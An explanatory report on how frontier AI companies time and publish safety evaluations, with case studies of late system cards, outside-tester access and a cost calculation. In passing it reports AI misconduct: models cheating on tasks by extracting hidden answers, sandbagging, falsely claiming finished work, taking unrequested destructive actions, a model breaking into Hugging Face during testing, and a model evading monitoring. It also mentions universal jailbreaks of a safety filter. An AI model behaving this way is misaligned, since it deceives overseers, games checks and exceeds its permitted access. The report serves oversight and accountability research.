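# Disclosing the safety evaluations of frontier AI models before or after deployment

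## What do AI companies test before a release, and what do they publish?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Definitions vary. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes systems up to a year behind the best, while some laws use the amount of computing power used in training. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build the best-known frontier models. Before releasing a new model, these companies run safety evaluations, which test whether the model can do, or tends to do, something that could cause serious harm. They then publish some of the results in a document usually called a system card, though some companies call it a model card.

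Testers measure a model's capabilities by scoring it on tasks such as breaking into a practice computer network or correcting a faulty laboratory protocol. They also study how it tends to behave when nobody has asked it to cause harm, including whether it lies to its user or deliberately underperforms on a test, which researchers call sandbagging.

Test scores depend heavily on the testers' methods. A model that fails a hacking task might have passed with better tools, a better prompt or more attempts. Elicitation is the effort testers put into drawing out a model's full ability. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, equip it with the best supporting software available, and still treat the score as a lower bound on what people may later get the model to do.

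Results also depend on scoring rules. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is roughly how long a human would need for software tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, in one case by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's estimate was about 11 hours when it counted those attempts as failures, more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes, and 71 hours, with an error range of 13 to 11,400, when it excluded them. METR did not endorse any of these numbers, and a reader who saw only one could not have known how much it depended on the treatment of cheating.

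### From a score to a decision

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for, which results count as dangerous and how it responds to them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of twelve companies. Nine set capability thresholds and nine state conditions for holding back a release, but only seven commit to eliciting a model's full capabilities during tests. Companies wrote the first frameworks voluntarily, but California now requires large developers to publish one.

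OpenAI's framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research, with two danger levels for each area. A model rated High significantly increases the risk from existing ways of causing severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model rated Critical could create an unprecedented way to cause such harm. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. For a Critical model, it also wants safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

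OpenAI staff first run automated tests, each with a score set in advance as a sign that the model may have crossed a threshold. They compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The group can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for slower and more expensive work such as laboratory studies. If the model has crossed it, staff write a Safeguards Report and the group judges whether the protections are good enough. The group only makes recommendations. OpenAI's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI also largely decides whether to involve outside evaluators, who take part when it thinks a release warrants deeper testing and finds such testing "available and feasible".

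### Inside one system card

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) came out on 5 February, the day of the model's release. The model writes software and can work through long programming jobs, running commands as it goes. The card begins with routine checks for content that OpenAI forbids, then describes the sandbox that confines the model and some training meant to stop it from destroying users' work. Most of the rest concerns the Preparedness Framework and covers what the model can do in each of the three areas and what protections OpenAI has put around it.

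The cybersecurity pages show most clearly how OpenAI turns test scores into a rating. OpenAI rates a model High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating a whole operation against a reasonably hardened target. No benchmark measures that directly, so OpenAI looked at past cyber incidents that did severe harm, concluded that each had required three skills, and matched a test to each skill.

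| Skill | Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting weaknesses | Professional-level "capture the flag" puzzles: break into a system and retrieve a hidden string | Level with its successor | Level with its predecessor |
| Consistency | CVE-Bench: exploit real vulnerabilities in web applications | 87% | 90% |
| Running an attack from start to finish | Cyber Range: 15 scenarios in simulated networks | 53% | 80% |

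OpenAI set a threshold on each of the three tests. It considers passing all three necessary for a High rating but not sufficient, because the tests leave out much of what makes a real attack hard. The simulated networks, for instance, are tidier and less well defended than real ones. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model belonged in the High category, but treated it as High because it could no longer rule that out.

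The two models differ less than the change of rating suggests. OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it lacked operational consistency, yet on the consistency test it is only three points from the model rated High. The large difference is on the Cyber Range, where a model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in sixteen tries. In two scenarios, the model rated High first succeeded by finding secrets in a logging service that OpenAI had left exposed by mistake. After OpenAI fixed this, the model solved one scenario as intended and failed the other. The card also contradicts itself about a scenario named Leaked Token. The text says GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved it, but the table shows that model failing and GPT-5.2-Codex passing. These problems don't make High the wrong rating, since it was the cautious choice. But readers of the card are relying on OpenAI's judgement about where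 to draw the line between ratings at least as much as on any particular number.

To its credit, OpenAI also printed results from outsiders that complicate the picture or look bad for the product:

- Irregular, a security firm, found that the model succeeded in 86% of runs on its network-attack challenges but solved nothing in a separate set of multi-stage scenarios.
- Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported a greater ability to sabotage AI research than in earlier models, along with occasional sandbagging.
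- Red-teamers, people who attack a system in order to test it, spent 1,375 hours trying to get past the filter for dangerous cyber requests. They found six "universal jailbreaks", methods that worked on every one of the sample requests. They were attacking the filter as attached to earlier models, and OpenAI judged that its other layers of protection were enough to go ahead.
- The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, built a universal jailbreak of its own in about ten hours.

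The safeguards pages, however, are a public summary of a fuller internal report that the Safety Advisory Group used. OpenAI left out details such as information that might help attackers. Omitting that information is reasonable, but it also means that nobody outside OpenAI can compare the summary with the original.

### Five events and three timings

"Tested before release" can describe different situations because the phrase covers five events that do not always happen in the same order.

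1. The test. Someone evaluates the finished model or a snapshot from earlier in training. Irregular and Apollo Research both worked on a near-final version of GPT-5.3-Codex.
2. The company's decision about how dangerous the model is and what safeguards it needs.
3. Internal deployment, when staff start using the model inside the company. This often happens before any outside release.
4. Outside release, which is what "deployment" means when it stands alone.
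5. Publication of the results.

Internal deployment is the easiest of these to overlook. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company let some staff use a model built for very long tasks, saw new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment evaluations had missed, and paused access. The company then built new evaluations from those failures, so staff had been using the model before adequate tests for it existed.

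Outside evaluators have seen little of this stage. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), they often received only the final version of a model, shortly before the public did. As an example of what such testing could not catch, Apollo cites a 2026 incident in which an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) now sets out different protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI's obligations for the internal deployment of GPT-5.3-Codex are disputed. Its framework at the time called for safeguards before large-scale internal use of a model with High cyber capability, but OpenAI later described that wording as ambiguous.

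Disclosures are usually dated relative to a model's release outside the company, so pre-deployment disclosure means giving results to a named audience before that release. In August 2026, OpenAI told the public that its forthcoming Astra model might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on 1 September, while the company was still preparing the safeguards for release. These disclosures gave the public a main finding early, but much less information than a full system card would.

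Release-day disclosure means publishing results at the same time as the model, as with GPT-5.3-Codex. Post-hoc disclosure comes after people have started using the model. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* dates METR's evaluation of it to 7 August. Companies also sometimes publish system cards late or not at all.

When OpenAI announced its current framework in April 2025, it promised to publish its findings with each frontier release. The framework's passage on disclosure commits the company to publishing the scope of testing, the evaluations in each area and the reasoning behind the decision for major deployments, but sets no deadline. OpenAI may redact or summarise this information to protect intellectual property or safety.

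Some disclosures are not tied to a release. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which non-public details could be published, and METR then published a joint account. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, regardless of when the companies release models.

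### Who sees the results, and on what terms

Whether a company disclosed its results "before deployment" also depends on the audience. Four outside organizations had access to GPT-5.3-Codex before its release. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, ran their own tests, and Irregular and Apollo Research had a near-final version. The public got the system card the day the model was released.

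An outside evaluator under contract may learn a good deal that it cannot disclose. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that evaluators sign non-disclosure agreements and that OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish, for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Under the contract excerpts that OpenAI released, an evaluator's findings are OpenAI's confidential information if they came from a model not yet public. OpenAI offers to pay evaluators, and the payment never depends on the result. METR declines payment but accepts free access.

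It is unclear how much a company's right to approve an evaluator's report constrains the evaluator in practice. METR reported that OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve its post on GPT-5.6 Sol, and that METR changed no conclusions as a result. It also said that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information, and asked readers not to mistake the exercise for formal oversight.

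Some newer arrangements go further. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month pilot in which six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI, with the right to explain publicly what limits they worked under. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers.

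### Why compare AI with medicine

Brundage and colleagues observe that public information about a model rarely lets an outsider tell whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. Medicine had the same problem long before AI did, because doctors and patients saw only the trial results that drug sponsors chose to publish. Journals and legislators responded with rules on registering and reporting trials, and researchers have since measured the effects of those rules. The reason to look at medicine is less that drugs resemble language models than that disclosure rules for AI are too new to have a comparable record.

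Registration means publicly recording a study and its planned measurements before the study begins. Selective reporting means choosing whether or how to report a study or measurement based on its result. One form, publication bias, is leaving whole studies unpublished because their results are unwelcome. Another, outcome reporting bias, is emphasising the favourable measurements in a published study and omitting or playing down the others. An AI developer that ran ten evaluations and put only the seven reassuring ones in its system card would be engaging in outcome reporting bias.

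## How often do safety results come out late or not at all?

Selective reporting is hard to detect from outside, because only the company knows which results it left out. Lateness is easier to check, because system cards are usually dated and can be compared with the model's release date. Even so, there appears to be no complete count of late system cards. The record consists mostly of individual cases, and people tend to write about the ones where something went wrong. These cases show that several large developers have published late, but not how often it happens.

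| Model | Public release | Safety results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025 | Short card on 16 April, longer version on 28 April | 22 days, then 34 |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 2025 | No card | – |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | Nothing by 17 July, card later | Unclear |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI) | 5 February 2026 | Card on 5 February | None |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think update (Google) | 12 February 2026 | No new results; card for Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February | 7 days, if both ran on the same model |
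| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 19 February 2026 | Card on 19 February | None |
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI, formerly xAI) | 9 July 2026 | Card dated 14 July | 5 days |

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" model that anyone could use for free. It advertised the model as its most capable yet and published no safety results with it.

When reporters asked why the model card was missing, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told them on 2 April that the company had tested the model before release and that a card was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). A day later, according to a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, Google's head of product for Gemini told the news site TechCrunch that there was no card because Google considered the release experimental. The two answers are compatible, but the second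 has larger consequences because it makes publication depend on a label Google chooses rather than on whether the public can use the model, which is what matters to everyone else.

The first model card came out 22 days after the release, and reports differ on whether it was six or eight pages long. Howays (2025) dates a fuller, 17-page version to 28 April. The 9 May version, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), covers both the March model and an updated model from 6 May. In it, Google promises a detailed technical report only once the 2.5 series is "generally available", its third label after "experimental" and "preview". That report seems to have come out in late June, three months after people started using the model.

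In the May card, Google disclosed that the March model had reached the alert threshold for one of the cyberattack "critical capability levels" in its safety framework, though not the level itself. At a critical capability level, a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm unless Google adds protections. Google sets an alert threshold well below each level as an early warning. The March model solved 75 of 76 easy tasks, 10 of 13 medium ones and 1 of 13 hard ones in Google's autonomous hacking tests. Google wrote that models might reach the critical level "in the foreseeable future" and that it would test more often and speed up its work on protections. These findings don't mean that the March release was dangerous, but they are the kind that system cards are meant to report.

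Google's April statement left open whether the company had tested this model for such dangers by its release on 25 March. The spokesperson named two kinds of pre-release testing: development evaluations, which staff run during training, and assurance evaluations, which staff outside the development team run to inform release decisions. In the card, Google describes its dangerous-capability tests as additional to both. Google also says there that its results for the previous model, Gemini 2.0, had made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach any critical level. It sets its alert thresholds low enough that, if a model stays below them, Google expects no model it develops before the next round of tests to reach a critical level. This is a reasonable way to schedule tests if abilities grow smoothly from one model to the next, but it also means a company can be confident about a release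 because of tests it ran on an older model.

Even the longer card left out results that Google had. Outside testers examined whether the model could help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but Google reported only its internal tests. This leaves a sizeable gap on chemical risks, because Google ran no open-ended expert assessment of them itself and pointed to the outside testers' work instead.

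Google was slow to say who those testers were. In April it didn't answer direct questions about whether the UK AI Security Institute had examined the model. Months later, Howays reports, a spokesperson told TIME that Google had shared the model with the institute and several outside firms, including Apollo Research. But the institute got it only after the March release.

On 29 August, PauseAI published an open letter in which 60 UK lawmakers accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They argued that it had broken a pledge on safety reporting from an international summit in Seoul in 2024. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, lists what they asked for:

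- Google should define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model.
- It should publish safety evaluations on a set timeline for every future release.
- It should name the government agencies and other outsiders who tested each model, and give the exact dates of their testing.

A spokesperson replied that Google was keeping its commitments and that its models undergo rigorous checks, "including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers". This was accurate but left out the order of events, which was the point of the complaint. The British government had been milder. When a member of parliament asked in July for its assessment of Google's compliance, the minister Feryal Clark answered that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements (Parallel Parliament, *Google*, 2025).

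### Other late and missing cards

OpenAI also published a system card late. It released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, in early 2025 and published the card weeks later, according to Nolan and Kahn. It decided not to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks. The pledge that leading companies made at the White House in 2023 gives this argument some support, since it covered only major releases more powerful than the best models of the time. But under this argument, the developer decides which of its models need a card.

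xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 in July 2025. On 17 July Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, found no card, and the company didn't answer questions about whether one existed. Dan Hendrycks, a safety researcher who advises xAI, said that it had run "dangerous capability evals" on the model, without giving the results. So in this case, as with Gemini, the tests apparently existed and the public couldn't see them. xAI did publish a card afterwards, but its exact date is hard to confirm, so the lag can't be stated in days.

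The dispute over Gemini 3 Deep Think concerns an update to an existing product, a mode in which Gemini spends longer reasoning before it answers. On 12 February 2026 Google shipped a new version that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, up from Gemini 3 Pro's 31.1%. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance", which this update appears to do. The Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks companies' safety promises, asked where the results were. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes Google's answers. A spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model applied. Asked again, the spokesperson added that Google had run further evaluations and that these confirmed the update was safe.

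Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February and published a separate card for it. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on this new model, which would mean that users had an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google pointed to its predecessor's results. This is plausible, but Google hasn't confirmed it. The complaint doesn't depend on this inference, because Google says it ran additional safety evaluations for the update, and it didn't publish them at launch.

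Grok 4.5 is a milder case than early reports suggested. SpaceXAI, the company formed when SpaceX bought xAI, launched the model publicly on 9 July 2026, a day after releasing it to users of the programming tool Cursor. Park (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6* that it came with no model card and no safety benchmarks. But SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is dated 14 July, five days after the public launch. It has sections on cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, and attempts to get around the model's refusals, although SpaceXAI says the card's main purpose is to show where the model is most useful. In the biology section, SpaceXAI calls the model's knowledge of potentially dangerous science "solid but sub-threshold" and lists scores on several tests, but doesn't give the threshold, so a reader can't tell how close the model came to it.

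SpaceXAI then changed one of the safety comparisons within a week. The comparison used CyberGym, a test of whether a model can reproduce known software vulnerabilities. The first version of the card listed Grok 4.5 at 80.4%, GPT-5.5 at 73.7% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at zero, with a footnote explaining that Anthropic's models had refused to take part. SpaceXAI's revised *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), dated 20 July, lists Opus 4.8 at 78.1% and adds two models that scored higher than Grok. SpaceXAI took the new figures from its competitors' system cards, using scores without safeguards where it could find them. Grok's own score didn't change, but it no longer looked like an outlier. SpaceXAI could make this correction only because other companies had published comparable results.

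### Releases that came with their results

Companies publish cards on release day often enough that reporters treat a missing one as news. OpenAI published the GPT-5.3-Codex card on the day of the release. Google did the same with Gemini 3.1 Pro, judging by the date in Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index. Park contrasts Grok 4.5 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which became generally available on the same day. OpenAI had published a detailed card for GPT-5.6, with examples of the model claiming work it hadn't done and taking destructive actions nobody had asked for. Park also credits Anthropic with safety documentation for every model since Claude 2, though that doesn't show how complete each document was.

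Some disclosures have come before release, as with the Critical rating of OpenAI's Astra model. In late September 2026, OpenAI held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns and said so publicly (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays release of latest artificial intelligence model over security concerns*). That same month, however, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including on loss of control, and that this might break Californian law (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

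Calculating a rate from these cases would require rules for which models need a card and when a model counts as released. GPT-4.1 could count as a missing card or as a model that never needed one, and Grok 4.5 could count as released when Cursor's users got it or a day later. A rule would also be needed for dating cards, because companies revise them in place. Google DeepMind's index lists the Gemini 2.5 Pro card under 27 June 2025, the day of its last update, which makes the card 94 days late. The first version was 22 days late, and the 17-page version was 34 days late. All three figures are defensible, but they give very different impressions of how promptly the company published.

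### What the largest dataset can and can't show

The closest thing to a systematic count covers other kinds of evaluation. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) examined the documents that developers published with 186 model releases and 248 later sources from developers and outsiders. It covered seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. Each entry was scored from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (an evaluation described in enough detail to understand properly). Of the developers' own entries, 1,302 (87%) were for material published at release and 191 (13%) were for later material.

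The 87% includes entries for evaluations that developers never reported, so it doesn't measure how often they reported on time. The 1,302 release-time entries are 186 releases times seven subjects, and a release counts under every subject even if the developer reported nothing on it. Adding up the figures that Reuel and colleagues give for missing evaluations shows that 873 of these entries, about two-thirds, are blank, which leaves 429 with any content. The 191 later entries probably all have content, since the researchers drew them from published evaluations. If so, about 31% of what developers reported came after release.

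Even the 31% figure is rough, because Reuel and colleagues scored the latest version of any document a developer had revised. Material that a company added weeks after a launch may therefore count as release-time reporting, and a history like that of the Gemini 2.5 Pro card could be largely missing from the data.

None of these percentages measures the reporting of dangerous-capability tests. Reuel and colleagues reviewed reports from the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Apollo Research but excluded them because they deal with subjects the study doesn't cover, such as biosecurity. A company might report weapons tests promptly but not disclose its carbon emissions, or the reverse. The sample also goes well beyond frontier models, with releases from universities and small non-profits going back to 2018.

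Reports published after a model's release tended to be fuller than those published with it. OpenAI released GPT-3.5 without a report and published fairness results about a year and a half later. Information on the environmental impact of Google's Gemini 2.0 and of Mistral Large appeared between six and eighteen months after release. Reuel and colleagues treat the pattern as preliminary because there are so few later entries. Extra time may well produce better reports, but the comparison would favour later ones even if it didn't, because a release gets an entry even when the developer published nothing, whereas a later entry exists only when someone published something.

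The researchers also interviewed ten people who develop or evaluate models, and some explained why results go unreported. One, at a for-profit company, said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said that the environment had become a touchy subject, so companies that didn't want to look bad reported nothing. These are only a few anonymous comments about social impacts, but they describe deliberate choices that a company might prefer to attribute to a backlog.

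### How long outside testers get

Results can also be late or thin because the testing started late. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects what system cards and evaluators have disclosed about how long outsiders had access to a model before its launch. Miclchen used an AI model for much of the research and spot-checked its work, so the list may contain errors, although most entries quote the original document.

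| Model | Launch | Outside tester | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI) | April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Under a week |
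| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (OpenAI) | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 8 days |

The first figure for o3 and o4-mini comes from OpenAI and the second from METR. They agree if OpenAI was counting working days. Gemini 2.5 Pro isn't on the list, but the UK institute had no time with it before launch.

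Most of these periods are between a few days and two weeks. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI says that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of this kind. Of the models in the table, only GPT-5 clearly comes close. METR first got a version of it on 10 July 2025, exactly 20 business days before the launch on 7 August, and spent three weeks evaluating it. Typical periods across the industry could be longer or shorter than these, since many developers don't disclose them. Outsiders may also have tested an earlier version than the one the public got.

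The later entries don't necessarily show a decline in testing time, because most of them describe a different kind of testing. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 about seven months before its launch in March 2023, and red-teamers had versions of GPT-4o for roughly two and a half months before it came out. Those experts were probing unfinished models over a long development period, while most of the later entries describe a single organization testing a nearly finished model. Red-teaming of GPT-4o continued until late June 2024, about six weeks after the launch on 13 May, so the system card that describes it can't have come out with the model.

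Evaluators who get only brief access to a model may also never publish a result. Apollo Research received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later. The model launched on 5 February. Apollo expected to need significant time to develop the necessary experiments, and it decided not to give a formal assessment. Anthropic reported this in the system card, so readers at least know that an outside evaluator had access to the model and reached no verdict.

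## What is lost when results come after deployment?

A company that publishes safety results after deploying a model may have run the tests before or after deployment. If it tested before, its staff knew the results when they decided to release the model, and only outsiders didn't. If it tested after, nobody knew the results at release, so even a company determined to hold back a dangerous model couldn't have acted on them.

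Outsiders often can't tell which of these has happened. Soon after Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the AI policy newsletter Transformer complained that it had "no idea if Google actually did any safety evaluations". OpenAI and Anthropic had recently warned that their models were close to being able to help people build biological weapons, and Google's model was supposedly better than theirs. The first card came out 22 days after the launch. Until then, people had only Google's word that it had tested the model.

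### Objecting, and deciding whether to use the model

Once a model is released, anyone who objects is asking the company to withdraw a product, which is a bigger request than asking it to wait. The British lawmakers who complained about Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote their letter five months after the release, and they mostly asked for better conduct next time.

The release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 shows what an outsider can do with earlier access. In June 2026 the Trump administration pushed OpenAI to stagger the release, and the model went first to around 20 companies that the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. The broad release followed on 9 July, about two weeks after the limited one. The government's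 power was informal. In Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), a White House official denied having approved anything and said that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies".

The public had some information during those two weeks too. Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's finding that the most powerful version, Sol, hadn't reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. In tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, it had found the beginnings of an exploit but hadn't produced a working one. An outside expert who disagreed with where OpenAI set the Critical threshold had time to say so before OpenAI released the model to everyone.

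Users lose the chance to see the results before choosing a model. Reuel and colleagues note that people deciding whether to adopt a model commonly rely on the developer's published results instead of running their own tests. Without published results, they have only the marketing. One reader commented under Transformer's article that they had used Gemini 2.5 "a lot in the past week" and now had to work out whether they could ethically continue. Most users probably wouldn't read a system card even if they had one, so this loss falls mainly on the businesses and public bodies that check before they buy. They also have more to lose, because a business that has built a product around a model has to undo that work if it changes its mind.

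### Harm before a restriction

If a model is dangerous and late results eventually lead to a restriction, the harm done in the meantime is due to the delay. xAI's Grok image generator is one of the few cases that show how fast such harm can build up. In early 2026, users of the social network X used Grok to make images of real women in bikinis and sexual poses. The New York Times (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok in nine days and conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of them sexualised women. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, put the total at about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. X restricted the feature on 14 January, though the separate Grok app reportedly continued to produce such images.

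These estimates come to between 200,000 and 270,000 images a day. They show how quickly harm can accumulate, whether or not xAI had test results that would have predicted it. Cyberattacks or biological weapons might instead cause no harm for months and then a great deal at once.

A developer that runs a closed model on its own servers can still switch it off after deployment. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The government believed that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all customers. On 30 June, it announced that the government had relaxed the controls (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Recall can therefore happen within a day, but it is too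 disruptive to do lightly.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can download a copy, modify it and run it privately. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers of open-weight models often have no practical way to monitor how people use them or to fix problems. If a later test shows that the model is dangerous, the developer can publish a warning and take down its own copy, but the copies already downloaded will still work.

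Chae and colleagues also examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, most of which are well short of the frontier. About three-quarters had safety-specific information in their documentation, but only 21% referred to an acceptable use policy, so even a developer that wanted to tell people to stop using its model would often have no agreed terms to cite.

### What the company has at stake after launch

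A company that gets a bad result before launch has a schedule to protect. After launch, it also has customers, revenue and a public claim that the product is safe. For example, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the reported bypass had turned up only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It also objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" on such grounds. Anthropic may well have been right about the flaws, but the number of customers doesn't affect how dangerous the model is, and a company can't use it as an argument until it has released the model. Bove adds that investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May and that it had recently filed papers for a stock market listing.

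A company that publishes late can also see what people are worried about before it finishes the report. It could answer those worries at length and say little about a problem that nobody has noticed. There is little direct evidence of companies doing this with system cards, and the nearest evidence concerns safety frameworks. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of these frameworks and found that 75% of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment. For 64% of the material changes, a reader of the company's own account of the revision wouldn't have learned which commitment had changed and in which direction. The figure was 30% when mentioning the type of commitment counted as enough. An AI model did much of the initial coding, so the percentages are somewhat uncertain. Still, a company that publishes results months after a release may be comparing them with thresholds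 that it has changed since the release.

Publishing on release day removes most of this opportunity, because the company has to decide what to disclose before it sees how the model is received. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, disclosed that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected. OpenAI might have found it harder to volunteer this after a month of good reviews.

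Public reaction can also improve a report. SpaceXAI revised its Grok 4.5 card less than a week after the first version, and the revised card made the model look less exceptional.

### An illustrative calculation

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how some of these losses depend on one another.

Let *p* be the chance that the results would lead someone to restrict the model, *h* the harm it does each day if it is dangerous, and *d* the number of days for which late disclosure leaves it in use. Then:

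expected loss = *p* × *h* × *d*

Suppose that *p* is 0.05, *h* is 1 unit of harm per day and *d* is 22 days, as it was for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The expected loss is then 1.1 units. If a model's weights are open, restricting it after release can't stop the harm, so *d* is however long the model stays dangerous. If that is a year, the expected loss is 18.25 units.

Disclosing first can also delay the benefits of release. Suppose it delays the release by 14 days and each day of delay loses *b* units of benefit. Waiting is then worthwhile if 14 × *b* is less than the expected loss. For the closed model, this means a daily benefit below about 0.08, or 8% of the daily harm that a dangerous model would do. For open weights, the limit is about 1.3, so waiting can be worthwhile even if a day's benefit is somewhat larger than a day's harm.

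| Situation | *p* | *d* | Expected loss | Waiting pays if a day's benefit is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model, someone always acts on a bad result | 0.05 | 22 | 1.1 | 0.08 |
| Closed model, someone acts half the time | 0.025 | 22 | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| Open weights, someone always acts | 0.05 | 365 | 18.25 | 1.3 |
| Open weights, someone acts half the time | 0.025 | 365 | 9.1 | 0.65 |
| Either kind, nobody acts | 0 | 22 or 365 | 0 | Never |

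How long results lag behind deployment matters much less for open-weight models than for closed ones. A developer that releases open weights and publishes its results the same day loses nearly as much as one that publishes them 22 days later. With a closed model, publishing on release day avoids most of the loss, provided that someone reacts quickly.

The calculation depends on several assumptions besides the numbers:

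- Someone acts on a bad result, and does so as soon as it comes out. If people need a week or two to read the results and organise a response, early disclosure is worth more than the table suggests, because that time passes before the release instead of after it.
- Harm is the same every day. The Grok images came in a burst. Criminals might also need weeks to learn what a new model can do, in which case the first 22 days would be among the safest.
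- Harm can be added up and traded against benefit. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, warn that powerful AI without safeguards could cause severe and possibly irreversible harm, though they note that experts disagree about how likely this is. People who take that possibility seriously may not accept a day's convenience as compensation for it.
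- *h* is the harm left after subtracting whatever good the dangerous model does. Without this assumption, the limit for open weights would be a good deal lower than 1.3, because stopping the release would also forgo a year of the model's benefits.
- The delay loses the whole benefit for 14 days. In the case of GPT-5.6, around 20 companies were using the model during a delay of about that length, so the real cost was smaller.
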